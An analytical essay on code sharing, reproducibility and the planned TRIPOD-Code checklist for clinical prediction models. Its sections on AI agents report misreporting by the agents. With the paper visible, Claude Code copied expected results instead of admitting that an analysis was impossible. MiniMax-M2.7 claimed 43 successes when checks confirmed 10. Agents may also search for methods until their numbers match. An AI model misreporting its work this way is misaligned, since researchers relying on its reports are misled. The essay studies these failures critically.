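The 5.3% comes from *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024). In March 2023 they searched PubMed Central for papers that mentioned both GitHub and Jupyter, a popular notebook format. They found 27,271 notebooks in 2,660 repositories, and 22,578 of the notebooks used Python. Their software tried to build a suitable environment for each notebook, install the packages its authors had listed and run the code without human help. Only 1,203 notebooks finished without an error, and 879 of these gave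 the same output as the authors' saved version. The table shows how the rates change depending on which total is used. We calculated all of the rates except the 5.3%.

| Python notebooks included | Number | Finished without error | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,578 | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Those with a standard list of packages | 15,817 | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Those whose listed packages all installed | 10,388 | 11.6% | 8.5% |

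The preprint's figure is a share of the largest total, so it counts 12,190 notebooks that were never rerun as failures. A missing or faulty package list is a real obstacle for a newcomer, and the low figure is a fair measure of how often everything works automatically. Of the notebooks that the software did rerun, about one in nine finished.

Nobody corrected mistakes during the test, so a notebook with one wrong file path failed even if a programmer could have fixed it in a minute. The test also compared each result with the output saved in the notebook, and that output may differ from the number in the paper. It left out R, which appears in about half of the audit's repositories.

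The 22% comes from inspecting repositories, not from running code. Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, graded the repositories of all 316 full papers accepted by one conference between 2018 and 2022. They called a model repeatable if its authors used a public dataset, listed the packages with exact versions and published the training code. They left the training itself for future work, so the 22% is the share of papers that met these three conditions. (The audit cites the version in the 2024 conference proceedings.)

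The published count of repeatable repositories is slightly wrong. The text gives 64 out of 163, which is 39% of the repositories and 20% of the papers, but the team reports 42% and 22%. The yearly figures add up to 69, which fits both percentages.

Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a repository rose from 30% to 74%, but the repositories' average score on five quality checks was 3.3 out of 5 in 2018 and 3.1 in 2022. Simkó and colleagues suggest that quality did not improve because the conference encouraged authors to publish code but nobody reviewed it. Thirteen of the links were broken or led to an empty repository.

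### Agents that repair the authors' code

Most of the notebook failures in 2023 came from poorly documented packages. AI agents can now often fix these problems. An agent is an LLM that can run commands on a computer, read the error messages and try again.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested two agents on the original code and data from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers turned the papers' results into 221 tasks. Ten of these lacked necessary data or code, and the right answer was to say so. For the rest, the researchers kept a result only if it came out the same in three manual runs.

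Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 93.4% of the tasks on average over three rounds. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 62.1%. The gap was wider for whole papers, where one wrong answer counted as failure. Claude Code solved 78.0% of these and Codex solved 35.8%. The archives still had their original hard-coded paths, missing packages and incomplete lists of requirements. Claude Code got past these problems every time. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because of a missing R package or a path to somebody else's computer.

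The researchers selected results they knew could be reproduced, so the 93.4% measures the agent's performance and is only weak evidence of how much social science code works. It still suggests that many of the notebooks that failed in 2023 would run today with an agent's help.

Given the spreadsheet, an agent could probably get the program in the invented "hip-delirium" repository to run, but it could not recover the missing data-preparation steps.

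In a second experiment, the researchers also gave the agents the published paper. Claude Code's overall score rose slightly, to 94.5%, but its accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%. It tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it could not run the analysis. Anyone using an agent to check a paper should therefore hide the paper's results from it where possible.

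### Machine learning papers with and without code

Agents can also try to reproduce papers released without code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared papers with and without released code, using 100 from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, normally from the experiment that needs the least computing to support the main claim, and set a tolerance and a limit on computing time. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the logs and output files to see whether the agent had produced the number. Its verdicts on success matched those of human graders with an F1 score of 0.82.

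The team tested four agents. The table gives the results for the strongest, which ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 95% intervals computed here.

| What the authors had released | Papers | Reproduced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) | 26% to 58% |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) | 15% to 44% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 4 (12%) | 5% to 27% |

Differences between the papers may explain part of the drop in agents' success from 41% with code to 12% without it. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers by what their authors released, so each row contains different papers. Authors who publish everything may describe their methods more clearly. The agents' task also differs, since an agent with the trained weights may only have to evaluate a finished model, while an agent without them must train one first. A fairer test would give agents the same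 papers twice, once with the code and once without.

The difference between 41% and 27% could easily be due to chance. The difference between 41% and 12% is harder to attribute to chance, and all four agents did worst on the papers without code. Together they succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts on those papers (10%), compared with 60 of 268 on the others (22%, computed here). So code probably helps, but we can't tell from this study how much.

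When agents had to write the code themselves, they often built the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. This was the most common mistake in the study, with 63 cases in 400 runs, 38 of them on papers without code. Unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their computing time budget on average, so lack of time was seldom the problem. The agents also judged their own work poorly. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, claimed 43 successes, but the check confirmed only 10 of its runs.

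The success rates are probably lower than the best agents could achieve, since the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Each agent also had only one attempt at each paper. No human tried to reproduce the same results on the same computers, so a near miss could be due to the agent, the hardware or an error in the paper.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

A second social science study, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), withheld the original code from AI agents. It used 48 economics and political science papers whose published code and data were known to reproduce the results. One LLM turned each paper into a description of its methods, with the results removed, and blank copies of its tables. The agents received only this material and the data, and had to write new code to fill in the tables. The study tested seven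 combinations of four LLMs and the software that lets them act as agents.

Between 75% and 91% of the regression coefficients that the agents produced had the same sign as the originals, but answering "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. On a stricter test, more than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. That agent ran GPT-5.4. A number within 2% of the original earned an A, and even the best agent averaged an A on only about a quarter of its tables.

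The team then had another LLM compare the agents' programs with the original code to find out why results differed. The most common cause was that the paper described its analysis incompletely or contradicted its own code. In one case, the dataset coded Democrats as 200, but the paper did not say so. An agent that guessed 200 got closer to the published table than one that guessed 100. The agents' own mistakes were the next most common cause.

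These explanations are tentative. People who checked a sample confirmed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but agreed with the stated cause for only 33 of those 49. The agents were also inconsistent. When Kohler and colleagues had two of them repeat their work on 20 papers, 25% to 32% of the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

### Cancer registry papers

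*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the audit's subject. The team chose 20 papers based on SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), a large US cancer registry. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received each paper, the registry data and the documentation, and wrote its own code. The team had split the papers into 2,190 claims, such as the mean age at diagnosis for a rare breast cancer. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5% of the published one.

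The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%) and came within 10% on another 76. The rate for individual papers ranged from 53% to over 99%. The table shows why it failed on the remaining 420. The answers in the last column are inferences from the team's descriptions of the failures.

| Reason for failure | Claims | Would the authors' code help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable or since revised | 251 | No |
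| Agent's mistake | 48 | Probably |
| Analysis not fully described | 47 | Yes |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | Partly |
| Cause unknown | 26 | Unclear |
| Suspected grading error | 20 | No |

Missing data were a far bigger obstacle than missing code. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its releases in April 2022, so outsiders can no longer rebuild some patient groups in older papers. If the authors' code had solved all 123 problems marked "yes", "probably" or "partly" in the table, the success rate would have risen only from 77% to 83% (computed here).

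The result may not carry over to prediction models. Most of the 20 papers report counts of cancer cases and deaths or compare survival, which usually involves fewer decisions than building a model. The registry's documentation is also unusually good, and the team collected it with considerable effort and expert help. The agent could see the published results too, although a separate check of its methods should have caught simple copying.

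Liu and colleagues also tested whether the conclusions depended on what Pollard calls "researcher degrees of freedom". For the 579 findings that the agent had reproduced in full, six LLM systems looked for other defensible ways to do the analysis and reran it with one choice changed at a time. They flagged 55 findings (9.5%) for which a different choice seemed to reverse or seriously weaken a main conclusion. Only 14 of these were flagged by more than one system.

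Most of the warnings behind the 9.5% figure may be false alarms. A team member with medical expertise examined ten flagged cases and found that nine were not serious problems. In one of the nine, the paper had reported no significant fall in deaths from bone sarcoma after the 1990s. An LLM selected patients using a different set of tumour codes, which added 3,974 records, and its analysis showed a significant improvement. The expert judged the new selection less defensible than the original because it changed which disease the analysis covered. The tenth case, on a rare melanoma of the head and neck, needs further review.

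If those ten cases were typical, a different choice might matter for about 1% of the findings, but ten cases are too few for a firm estimate. The test also excluded the 322 findings that the agent could not fully reproduce, some of which come from the least clearly described analyses.

### Whether agents make shared code unnecessary

About 3,500 of the studies in the audit shared no code. If an agent can rebuild their analyses from the text and the data, readers may be able to check many of them without waiting for the authors to publish code. This would also be cheap, judging by the machine learning study, where an attempt cost about $12 and a confirmed reproduction $66, including computing time.

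Rebuilding an analysis from a paper's text can catch errors that rerunning the original code would repeat. Suppose a paper says that its model uses only diagnoses known on the first day in hospital, but the program accidentally includes diagnosis codes that staff added after discharge. An agent that follows the text would get a lower AUROC, and the difference would show that something was wrong.

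But the agent could not tell what had gone wrong, because its code follows the paper's description and the fault lies in what the authors did. Kohler and colleagues could explain most of their discrepancies because they had the original code for comparison. Without that code, a reader who gets a different result has to guess whether the agent misunderstood the paper, the paper left something out, or the authors made a mistake.

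If a paper does not say how the team handled missing results, an agent has to choose a method. In the lactate example from the first section, that choice could halve or double a patient's predicted risk. The program would run whichever method the agent chose, and it might look reasonable to a reviewer.

An agent that knows the published answer could also try one method after another until its results match. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports that a subtle change in the instructions can push agents to do this. A match found this way does not show that the original study used the same method, or that the method was sound.

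The larger problem in medicine is access to patient data, because hospital records are often confidential. The agent studies all used data that the researchers could get, and the machine learning study excluded papers whose data were closed. *Development and Validation of Prediction Models for Severe Complications After Acute Ischemic Stroke* carefully shares its code, trained models and step-by-step instructions on GitHub, but other researchers need a written agreement and permission from an ethics board to get the patient records. An agent without that access could read the code but not reproduce the results.

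Some data are closed even to researchers who want to test a model on new patients. *The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms* describes a model for inflammatory bowel disease that its developers built with US Veterans Health Administration records, which outsiders cannot use. Another team then tested the model on a commercial dataset whose licensing terms also prevent public access. Readers could not rerun either study without special access.

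Code matters more when the data are closed, because it may be the only detailed record of the analysis that an outsider can examine. A hospital with similar patients can also run the code on its own records. When the data are open, researchers can use the authors' code to find errors that are not apparent from the paper. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper published with a notebook that let other researchers rerun the analysis, which eventually led to a retraction.

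Agents change which parts of a repository are worth the most effort. They can often repair a wrong path or a missing package, so these faults matter less than they did a few years ago, but they cannot restore a preparation step that the authors did by hand or left out of the repository. For a reader with an agent, an untidy repository that contains every step from the raw records to the final table is more useful than a well-documented one that begins with a finished spreadsheet. The audit's questions do not cover completeness, so they favour the well-documented repository.

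### Working code and doubtful data

A model can pass every test described so far and still be useless because its data are unreliable. Gibson, White and colleagues examined two popular stroke and diabetes datasets in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research* (2026). Both datasets are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share data and practise analysis. The team, which included Gary Collins, who also worked on the audit, found 125 published studies that had used the datasets to build prediction models.

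The researchers checked the datasets against nine TRIPOD+AI items on the origin of data. The datasets scored zero out of nine, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where the study's lead author works. Nothing showed when, where, why or how the records were collected, and the researchers could not verify that the records described real patients.

The data looked suspicious. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicate patient records and very few missing values, whereas real hospital records usually have many gaps. Duplicates can inflate a model's measured performance because copies of a record may end up in both the training and test data.

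Authors who named a source for the stroke data gave different ones. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, one to clinical volunteers and one to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. When critics questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. The journal *Scientific Reports* later retracted the paper because the authors could not show where the data came from or whether they were accurate. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles based on the two datasets, according to QUT.

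Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to say where their data came from and that the two datasets did not break its rules. It called synthetic data on the site "entirely legitimate" for development and comparing methods, but said it was not meant as primary evidence for medical decisions. These comments do not establish whether the two datasets are synthetic, real or a mixture.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that developers had built 11 others into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke calculators were still online when the article appeared. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers.

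Such studies are easier to reproduce than most honest work with hospital records, because anyone can download the data. A tidy repository with the dataset, package versions and a fixed seed would do well in the audit and meet the conditions that Simkó and colleagues set for a repeatable model. An agent could probably recover the published AUROC within minutes, but none of these checks covers where the patients came from.

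Open data at least let sceptical readers check for problems. A few lines of code are enough to count duplicates and missing values, and sometimes no code is needed. Gibson and his supervisor, Adrian Barnett, found another paper in *Scientific Reports* on a model trained to detect strokes from photographs. One of its Kaggle datasets included pictures of Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney, some of them more than once. A reverse image search showed that many of the other pictures were of people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. The journal has added a warning to the paper while it investigates.

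## Journal policies, incentives and the TRIPOD-Code checklist

Authors have the most reason to publish their code shortly before a journal accepts their paper, when the editor can still reject it. Many journals only encourage authors to share code, some require it, and a few check that the code is online before publishing the paper.

### Rules at three journals with high rates

In the audit, more than half of the papers from each of *npj Digital Medicine*, *PLOS Digital Health* and *PLOS Medicine* had code, but the journals' rules differ. *npj Digital Medicine* tells authors how to write a code availability section, and Sounack and colleagues quote its rule that editors "reserve the right to decline the manuscript if important code is unavailable". (They cite the page of a sister journal, *npj Computational Materials*, which probably has the same policy.) The rule allows editors to reject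 a paper without code but doesn't require them to. Springer Nature's *Our Code Policy* lets reviewers ask to see the code, and some of the publisher's titles, such as the Nature journals, require authors to submit it for review, but readers can't use code that only the reviewers see.

PLOS's *Materials, Software and Code Sharing* policy applies by default to all of the publisher's journals, including *PLOS Digital Health*. PLOS expects authors to publish the code behind their findings, and may make this a condition of publication if the code is central to the paper. The preprint makes the policy sound stricter than it is by mentioning a requirement that software stay usable through later versions and upgrades. That requirement applies only to papers whose main subject is a piece of software, so an ordinary prediction study comes under the milder rule on publishing code.

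Until this year, *PLOS Medicine* also expected authors to share code but did not require it. Under PLOS's *Code Sharing Guidance*, authors who submit a paper from 22 April 2026 must publish all the code they wrote that relates directly to their findings, even if they cannot share their data. The only exceptions are for legal or ethical reasons. *Requiring code sharing to strengthen transparency and trust in research* (Lumbard, Cadwallader and Soper, 2026) describes the rest of 2026 as a soft start, with sharing mandatory from 2027. The journal will ask authors to make their code public when it runs its checks before acceptance.

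The new rule cannot explain the journal's rate of 52.6% in the audit, because the search ended in August 2025. Lumbard and colleagues report almost the same rate, 53%, for all *PLOS Medicine* articles published in 2025. About half of the journal's papers therefore came with code when PLOS expected code sharing but did not require it.

The audit team noticed that some other journals with low code-sharing rates also have written policies encouraging authors to publish code, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, which does not name them. Such policies can be very mild. BioMed Central's *Software and code sharing*, which may not apply to any of those journals, treats submission as a promise to make new code available to any researcher who wants it, but only encourages authors to make it public. An author could therefore keep the promise by emailing the code to researchers who ask for it.

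Sounack and colleagues note that the four journals with the highest code-sharing rates all give guidance on code, and suggest that journals' expectations help explain the differences in rates. But four journals picked for their high rates cannot show that guidance works if journals with low rates also give guidance. A fair test would be to classify the policies of all 71 journals without looking at their rates, then compare rates between the policy groups.

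### What changes when journals require code

The clearest evidence comes from *PLOS Computational Biology*, which since 30 March 2021 has required authors to share any code that supports their paper unless ethical or legal restrictions prevent it, as Cadwallader, Mac Gabhann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Advancing code sharing in the computational biology community*. Under PLOS's *Code Availability*, an editor must approve every exemption, and the journal can correct or retract a paper if undisclosed restrictions are discovered later. The proportion of articles sharing code rose from 53% in 2019 to 87% among 2021 articles submitted under the new rule. It has since reached 96%, according to the bibliography website Digital Scholarship.

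A rise of 34 percentage points in two years is too steep to be just part of a general trend. At the five AI conferences discussed earlier, sharing took ten years to rise by 56 points. But Cadwallader and colleagues say that most of the journal's authors were already sharing code voluntarily, and that it introduced the rule because its community wanted a firmer policy. A clinical journal where hardly anyone has published code before might get a smaller rise or more complaints. Some authors who disliked the rule may also have sent their papers to other journals, which would raise this journal's rate without persuading anyone to share.

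*PLOS Biology* requires code sharing for manuscripts submitted from 1 January 2026. For three years before that, its editors asked authors to publish the code for every accepted article and met almost no resistance, according to Pariente and Cadwallader (2026) in *Formalizing our commitment to code sharing*. Some articles that used code were still published without it. Pariente and Cadwallader attribute this partly to confusion. Authors are less familiar with the code check than with any other check the journal makes before acceptance, and some may not recognize that they have written code. The policy therefore states that custom code run inside commercial programs such as SPSS or Microsoft Office counts. This could matter for prediction models too, since some clinical teams work mainly in such programs.

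It is too early to judge the two rules from 2026, but their different starting dates will help show whether they increase code sharing. The *PLOS Biology* rule took effect in January 2026, *PLOS Medicine* will enforce its rule from 2027, and other PLOS journals still have the default policy. If sharing jumps at each journal when its rule takes effect, but not at the others, the rule is the likely cause.

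*The BMJ* was the first medical journal to require code, according to Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues. *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* (Loder, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024) announced the change. Since 1 May 2024, authors have had to submit their analytical code as a supplementary file, which the journal publishes with the article, according to Open Pharma's *Weekly digest*. The file is easy to find from the paper, but Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues prefer open repositories because links to supplements often stop working. The audit did not open supplements, so it would have counted a paper that follows *The BMJ*'s rule as sharing code without grading the code.

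Most of these checks establish only that the code is public. At *PLOS Medicine*, reviewers can choose whether to look at the code, and authors are responsible for its quality. A quick look before acceptance would be worthwhile, since 40 of the 420 links that the audit's software could test led to no code. It would do less to improve the quality of the code. At the medical imaging conference described earlier, the share of papers with a repository more than doubled while the average quality score stayed about the same.

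Hamilton and colleagues reviewed medical research and found that the effect of mandatory policies on sharing data (not code) varied substantially between journals, according to the abstract on Digital Scholarship.

### Whether TRIPOD+AI changed what authors do

In 2025, about 30% of papers that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 12% of those that cited only the older TRIPOD. Sounack and colleagues link this difference to TRIPOD+AI's item on code and to earlier evidence that reporting guidelines can influence authors' behaviour. They add that differences in study type or journal may explain part of the gap.

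The preprint cites three earlier studies, but they are weak evidence about code sharing because all three measured the quality of the written papers and none measured whether authors released code. One followed a surgical journal before and after it made reporting guidelines mandatory, so it tested checklists together with enforcement. Another evaluated the endorsement of PRISMA, a checklist for systematic reviews. The third compared meta-analyses that mention PRISMA with those that don't. This comparison has the same weakness as the audit's, because careful authors may be more likely to mention a checklist.

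Authors who cite TRIPOD+AI may use different methods from the rest. Machine learning researchers have a clear reason to choose a checklist with "AI" in its name, and may also be more used to publishing code. Suppose that 35% of machine learning studies and 8% of other studies shared code in 2025, whichever checklist they cited. To produce the observed rates, machine learning would have to account for about 80% of the papers citing TRIPOD+AI but only 14% of those citing TRIPOD. A difference that large is hard to believe, and 35% is already a high estimate, because the two reviews of machine learning in cancer care found code for at most 22% and 7% of papers. Methods alone therefore probably do not explain the gap.

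Journal choice does not seem to be enough to explain the difference either. If 20 of the 101 papers citing TRIPOD+AI had appeared in the four journals with the highest code-sharing rates, and had shared code at those journals' combined rate of 57.5%, the other 81 would still have a rate of about 23%, nearly twice that of the TRIPOD group.

But these differences can have a larger effect together, and training is harder to adjust for. A researcher who learned to program in an open-source community may publish code out of habit, use machine learning, choose a digital health journal and pick the newest checklist. Using the checklist would then be another sign of that training.

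Several comparisons could separate these explanations:

- **The same kind of paper.** The audit's public data already include each paper's journal and year. Someone could add the type of model and compare papers that match on all three. This would not remove differences in training.
- **The same research groups over time.** If groups that switched from TRIPOD to TRIPOD+AI began to share more code, while groups that kept the old version did not, stable habits could not explain the change.
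- **A randomized trial.** A journal could send half of its authors the checklist and the other half its usual instructions. It would need about 330 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 20% (computed here). A third group could get the checklist and a reminder from an editor, which would show how much enforcement adds.

As TRIPOD+AI replaces the older version, changes in sharing rates will offer a rougher test of whether the checklist causes authors to share code. If it does, the overall rate should rise from 16% towards 30% as more authors use it. If its first users were already more open than their colleagues, the rate among papers citing TRIPOD+AI should fall as everyone else adopts it, and the overall rate should change little.

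### Why researchers keep their code to themselves

Privacy is the most obvious reason for not sharing in medicine, but it applies much more to data than to code. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues say that the barriers to sharing sensitive data generally do not apply to analytical code, and Wu and colleagues agree. However, *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine* (Celi, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) advises caution with word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) made from detailed patient notes, because private information could leak into them. A notebook can also contain patient records if its author saved it with the output showing. Authors can usually fix these problems by removing the output or the file.

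Contracts can be a firmer obstacle to sharing code. Some companies that supply health data do not let researchers publish code that could reveal something about the data, according to *Building transparency and reproducibility into the practice of pharmacoepidemiology and outcomes research*. PLOS may grant exemptions for contractual restrictions. One of its sample statements comes from a study of food retailers' data, where outsiders can get the statistical code only if a university committee approves their request.

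Commercial interest explains some well-known cases of unshared code. Wu and colleagues mention Google's breast cancer detection model, which critics said nobody could reproduce because the paper lacked both code and sufficient detail. But in Wu and colleagues' sample, papers from industry shared code only slightly less often than papers from universities and hospitals, where most authors also kept their code private and a company's wish to protect a product cannot be the main reason. PLOS also lets authors keep all rights to their published code and sell it later, so readers can inspect an analysis without being allowed to reuse it.

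The effort involved is probably the most common reason researchers don't share code. Celi and colleagues sum up the problem as "Effort outweighs reward." In *Why Open Code Matters*, Cho and Pawson (2025) asked two academic editors of *PLOS Digital Health* about it. One of them, MinJae Woo, a data scientist at Clemson University, said that preparing code for publication can take days or weeks. Researchers have to reorganize files, explain the logic, remove sensitive file paths and write down dependencies that everyone on the team already knew. Preparing the invented "hip-delirium" program took only an afternoon because its analysis fits in seven lines.

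After researchers share their code, they get questions about it. Woo finds that a few are insightful, but many come from readers who have misunderstood the code or lack context. Answering them all takes time that junior researchers in particular don't have, and ignoring them can look evasive. Martin Frasch, the other editor, adds that researchers worry about looking amateurish or about competitors using their work before they can publish their next paper. But Frasch considers the greatest barrier to be that universities count papers and grants and give little or no formal credit for good code.

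AI agents can now do much of the work of tidying code, which should make it easier to publish. But they cannot explain why a team excluded certain patients unless someone wrote the reason down.

### Citations as a reward

Researchers would have a selfish reason to publish their code if doing so brought more citations. Wu and colleagues found that healthcare AI papers that used public data and shared their code received on average 110% more citations than papers that did neither. They present this as a benefit of open practices, but it is a correlation.

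First, the comparison is between papers that differ in both data and code, so it cannot show how much the code contributes. Public datasets attract citations even without shared code. A team that develops a new model for MIMIC will usually compare it with earlier MIMIC models and cite those papers, but few outsiders can compare their own models with one built on a single hospital's private records.

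The conferences in the study also had more public data and more code than the journals, and researchers may cite conference papers at a different rate for reasons unrelated to openness. Well-funded groups may have both the staff to prepare code and the reputation to attract readers. Authors may also take more trouble over a paper's repository because they expect the paper to be influential and widely cited.

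Averages can also mislead, because a few papers get far more citations than the rest. If 99 papers have 10 citations each and one has 1,110, the average is 21, which is 110% more than for a group in which every paper has 10. Wu and colleagues found that papers with code tended to have more citations across the whole range, so outliers do not explain the entire difference. But the two groups overlapped so much that, according to Wu and colleagues, an individual researcher might not notice a difference.

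A better test would compare papers from the same venue and year that use the same dataset. Another test could use journal mandates, which make some authors share code they would not otherwise have shared. Citations of their papers could be compared with those of similar papers from just before the mandate.

Other rewards depend less on counting citations. Woo argues that published code gives young researchers a portfolio of their skills, and that open code allows an honest mistake to be corrected instead of leading to speculation about misconduct. Frasch wants promotion committees to count code as research output and suggests using the proposed QIC-Index, which rates quality, impact and collaboration. Such a score would need a reliable way to judge code quality, and the audit's experience with judging whether comments were "sufficient" suggests that this is difficult. Wu and colleagues mention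 a simpler incentive, Stanford Medicine's awards for reproducible research.

### Sharing code between hospitals with MEDS

A hospital that cannot release its records can still run another team's program on them, as long as the program can read them. Usually the program cannot, because every hospital stores its records differently. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is meant to solve this. An international group led by Matthew McDermott of Columbia University, and including Tom Pollard of the audit team, described it in the journal *NEJM AI* on 28 May 2026.

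MEDS turns every record into a timeline. Each row states which patient it concerns, when something happened and what it was, according to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*. For one of the invented hip patients, the rows might look like this:

| Patient | Time | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 March, 08:10 | Admission | – |
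| 17 | 3 March, 09:25 | Haemoglobin | 11.2 |
| 17 | 4 March, 14:00 | Hip surgery | – |
| 17 | 6 March, 02:30 | Delirium | – |

A program could take each patient's last haemoglobin result before surgery and ignore anything recorded later. If the Portuguese and Swedish hospitals both converted their records to this format, the same code could select the inputs at both, and no patient data would have to leave either hospital. The repository could then include data preparation code that others can use, whereas "hip-delirium" had only a path to a finished spreadsheet.

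Even with the timeline, somebody would still have to match hospitals' names and units for each test, because MEDS does not require a common medical vocabulary. This matters less if each hospital trains its own version of a model on whatever terms it uses, which is one of the main purposes of MEDS. Whoever converts MIMIC must also choose times for its diagnostic codes, which have no time stamps. Choosing a time that is too early would bring back the label leakage described in the first section.

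By the time of the article, 21 institutions in 12 countries had adopted MEDS, and 27 papers and preprints had used it. Columbia DBMI reports that projects using it needed 33% to 70% fewer lines of code. These figures come from the standard's developers, and 27 papers is very few compared with the thousands of prediction studies that appear each year.

### How a Delphi survey will choose the checklist's items

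MEDS deals with data format, while TRIPOD-Code is meant to specify what authors should provide with their code. Woo says researchers often hesitate to share code because they are unsure what is "good enough," and Deborah notes that they have little guidance on what a well-organized collection of code looks like.

Pollard and colleagues plan to develop the checklist in five stages, following published advice from the EQUATOR Network, an organization that promotes good reporting of health research. The audit is the first stage, and its results help an eight-person executive committee draw up a list of possible items.

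The second stage is a Delphi survey, a method for finding out where a group of experts agrees without bringing them together. Participants answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. They see arguments without names attached, so a famous professor is less likely to sway the rest than by speaking first in a meeting.

The committee plans to invite at least 200 people from many countries, including researchers, doctors, journal editors, funders, regulators and patients. They will rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 meaning "I don't know", and can propose new items. An item passes if at least 70% of respondents give it a 4 or 5. The committee will hold two rounds, and a third if it thinks one is necessary.

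Suppose that 150 people rate the item "List the version of every package". In the first round, 98 agree (65%), 30 don't know and 22 disagree, so the item falls short of the required level of agreement. Before the second round, everyone sees their own answer, the group's ratings and the comments, perhaps including one from a researcher whose results changed after a package update. If 16 of the undecided people now agree, support reaches 76% and the item goes forward.

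An "I don't know" answer counts against an item as much as a "no". A patient or doctor who has never heard of a software dependency could therefore make a useful technical item less likely to be accepted by answering honestly, although the explanations between rounds should help.

How the committee recruits participants could push the result in the other direction. It will find them through its professional networks, earlier TRIPOD surveys, responses to publications about the project, and social media. People who answer such invitations probably care more about open code than the average author of a prediction study and are more likely to find its demands reasonable.

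In the third stage, about 15 participants will join the committee for an online meeting to discuss the items and vote. An item again needs 70% support, and those with 60% to 69% are borderline and get further consideration. The plan does not make clear whether all eight committee members will vote. If they do, they will have about a third of the votes, and an item supported by all 15 participants but opposed by the whole committee would be borderline, with 65%. The committee proposes decisions on borderline items but must send them back to the participants for approval or further discussion.

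Authors, doctoral students, reviewers and editors will then try out a draft and report any unclear wording. The fourth stage is writing the final checklist and the paper that explains it. In the fifth, the committee will publish both free of charge, if possible in several journals at once.

By late November 2026, the team had published the plan and the audit but not the checklist. Deborah describes TRIPOD-Code as still in development, and Asharq Al-Awsat reports that experts are helping to decide what a repository should contain. Pollard and colleagues did not set a release date in their plan.

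### What the checklist will cover

TRIPOD-Code will set minimum requirements for reporting on the code of studies that develop, update or validate a prediction model. Pollard and colleagues expect it to cover dependencies, licences, long-term archiving, and whether the code is modular, tested and reproducible. Authors will address some items in the paper and others in the repository.

TRIPOD-Code will not require authors to share patient data or replace the main TRIPOD checklist or the large literature on good programming. The finished model is a separate matter, and the team may give some advice on it or refer authors to other standards.

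The most important open question is how the checklist will treat completeness. Pollard and colleagues want it to promote complete code, but the audit's questions did not cover completeness. If the list of items follows those questions too closely, a participant in the Delphi survey will have to propose an item on completeness.

### Objections to another checklist

Authors can tick boxes carelessly or untruthfully, a criticism Wu and colleagues make of reproducibility checklists in general. They add that a checklist does not itself test a method. Both concerns apply to TRIPOD-Code. Because it covers reporting, an author might comply by stating that the code has no tests and no list of versions. But false answers about code are easier to catch than most. An editor can open a link in seconds, and an ordinary program can look for a licence. Checking whether the data preparation is complete requires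 a person or a more careful AI check than the audit's. If journals check only the easy items, authors will have little reason to spend time on the difficult ones.

More demands could also discourage people from sharing at all. A researcher may read a long list of requirements and decide not to upload an untidy script, even though such a script can show how the team handled missing values. Frasch asks colleagues to accept unpolished code if it is good enough to repeat a study. However, *Building transparency and reproducibility into the practice of pharmacoepidemiology and outcomes research* warns that long scripts without explanations give "a false sense of transparency".

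The experience of *PLOS Biology* suggests that most authors will accept a modest request, though an editor may never hear from those who submit elsewhere. A short list of essential items with some optional advice would reduce the risk of losing authors, and the committee plans to sort possible items into those two groups. The essential items should include every step of the analysis and the package versions, while tests and a modular structure could be optional for a short script.

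The last objection is that the committee writing TRIPOD-Code also chose the features on which the audit graded repositories, and evidence of poor repositories supports the case for the committee's checklist. The committee includes TRIPOD's lead authors, Gary Collins and Karel Moons, who are also editors in chief of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, the journal that published the plan for the checklist. Collins is also a statistical editor at *The BMJ*, and other members of the team hold the posts at *PLOS Digital Health* and *npj Digital Medicine* mentioned earlier.

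Sounack and colleagues declare all of these positions except the committee's double role, which is clear from their description of the methods. It also makes sense for people who know prediction research well to write its guidelines. The interests matter more for the team's interpretation of the counts than for the counts themselves, especially for the suggestion that TRIPOD+AI led authors to share more code. Researchers with no part in TRIPOD would be best placed to test that claim.
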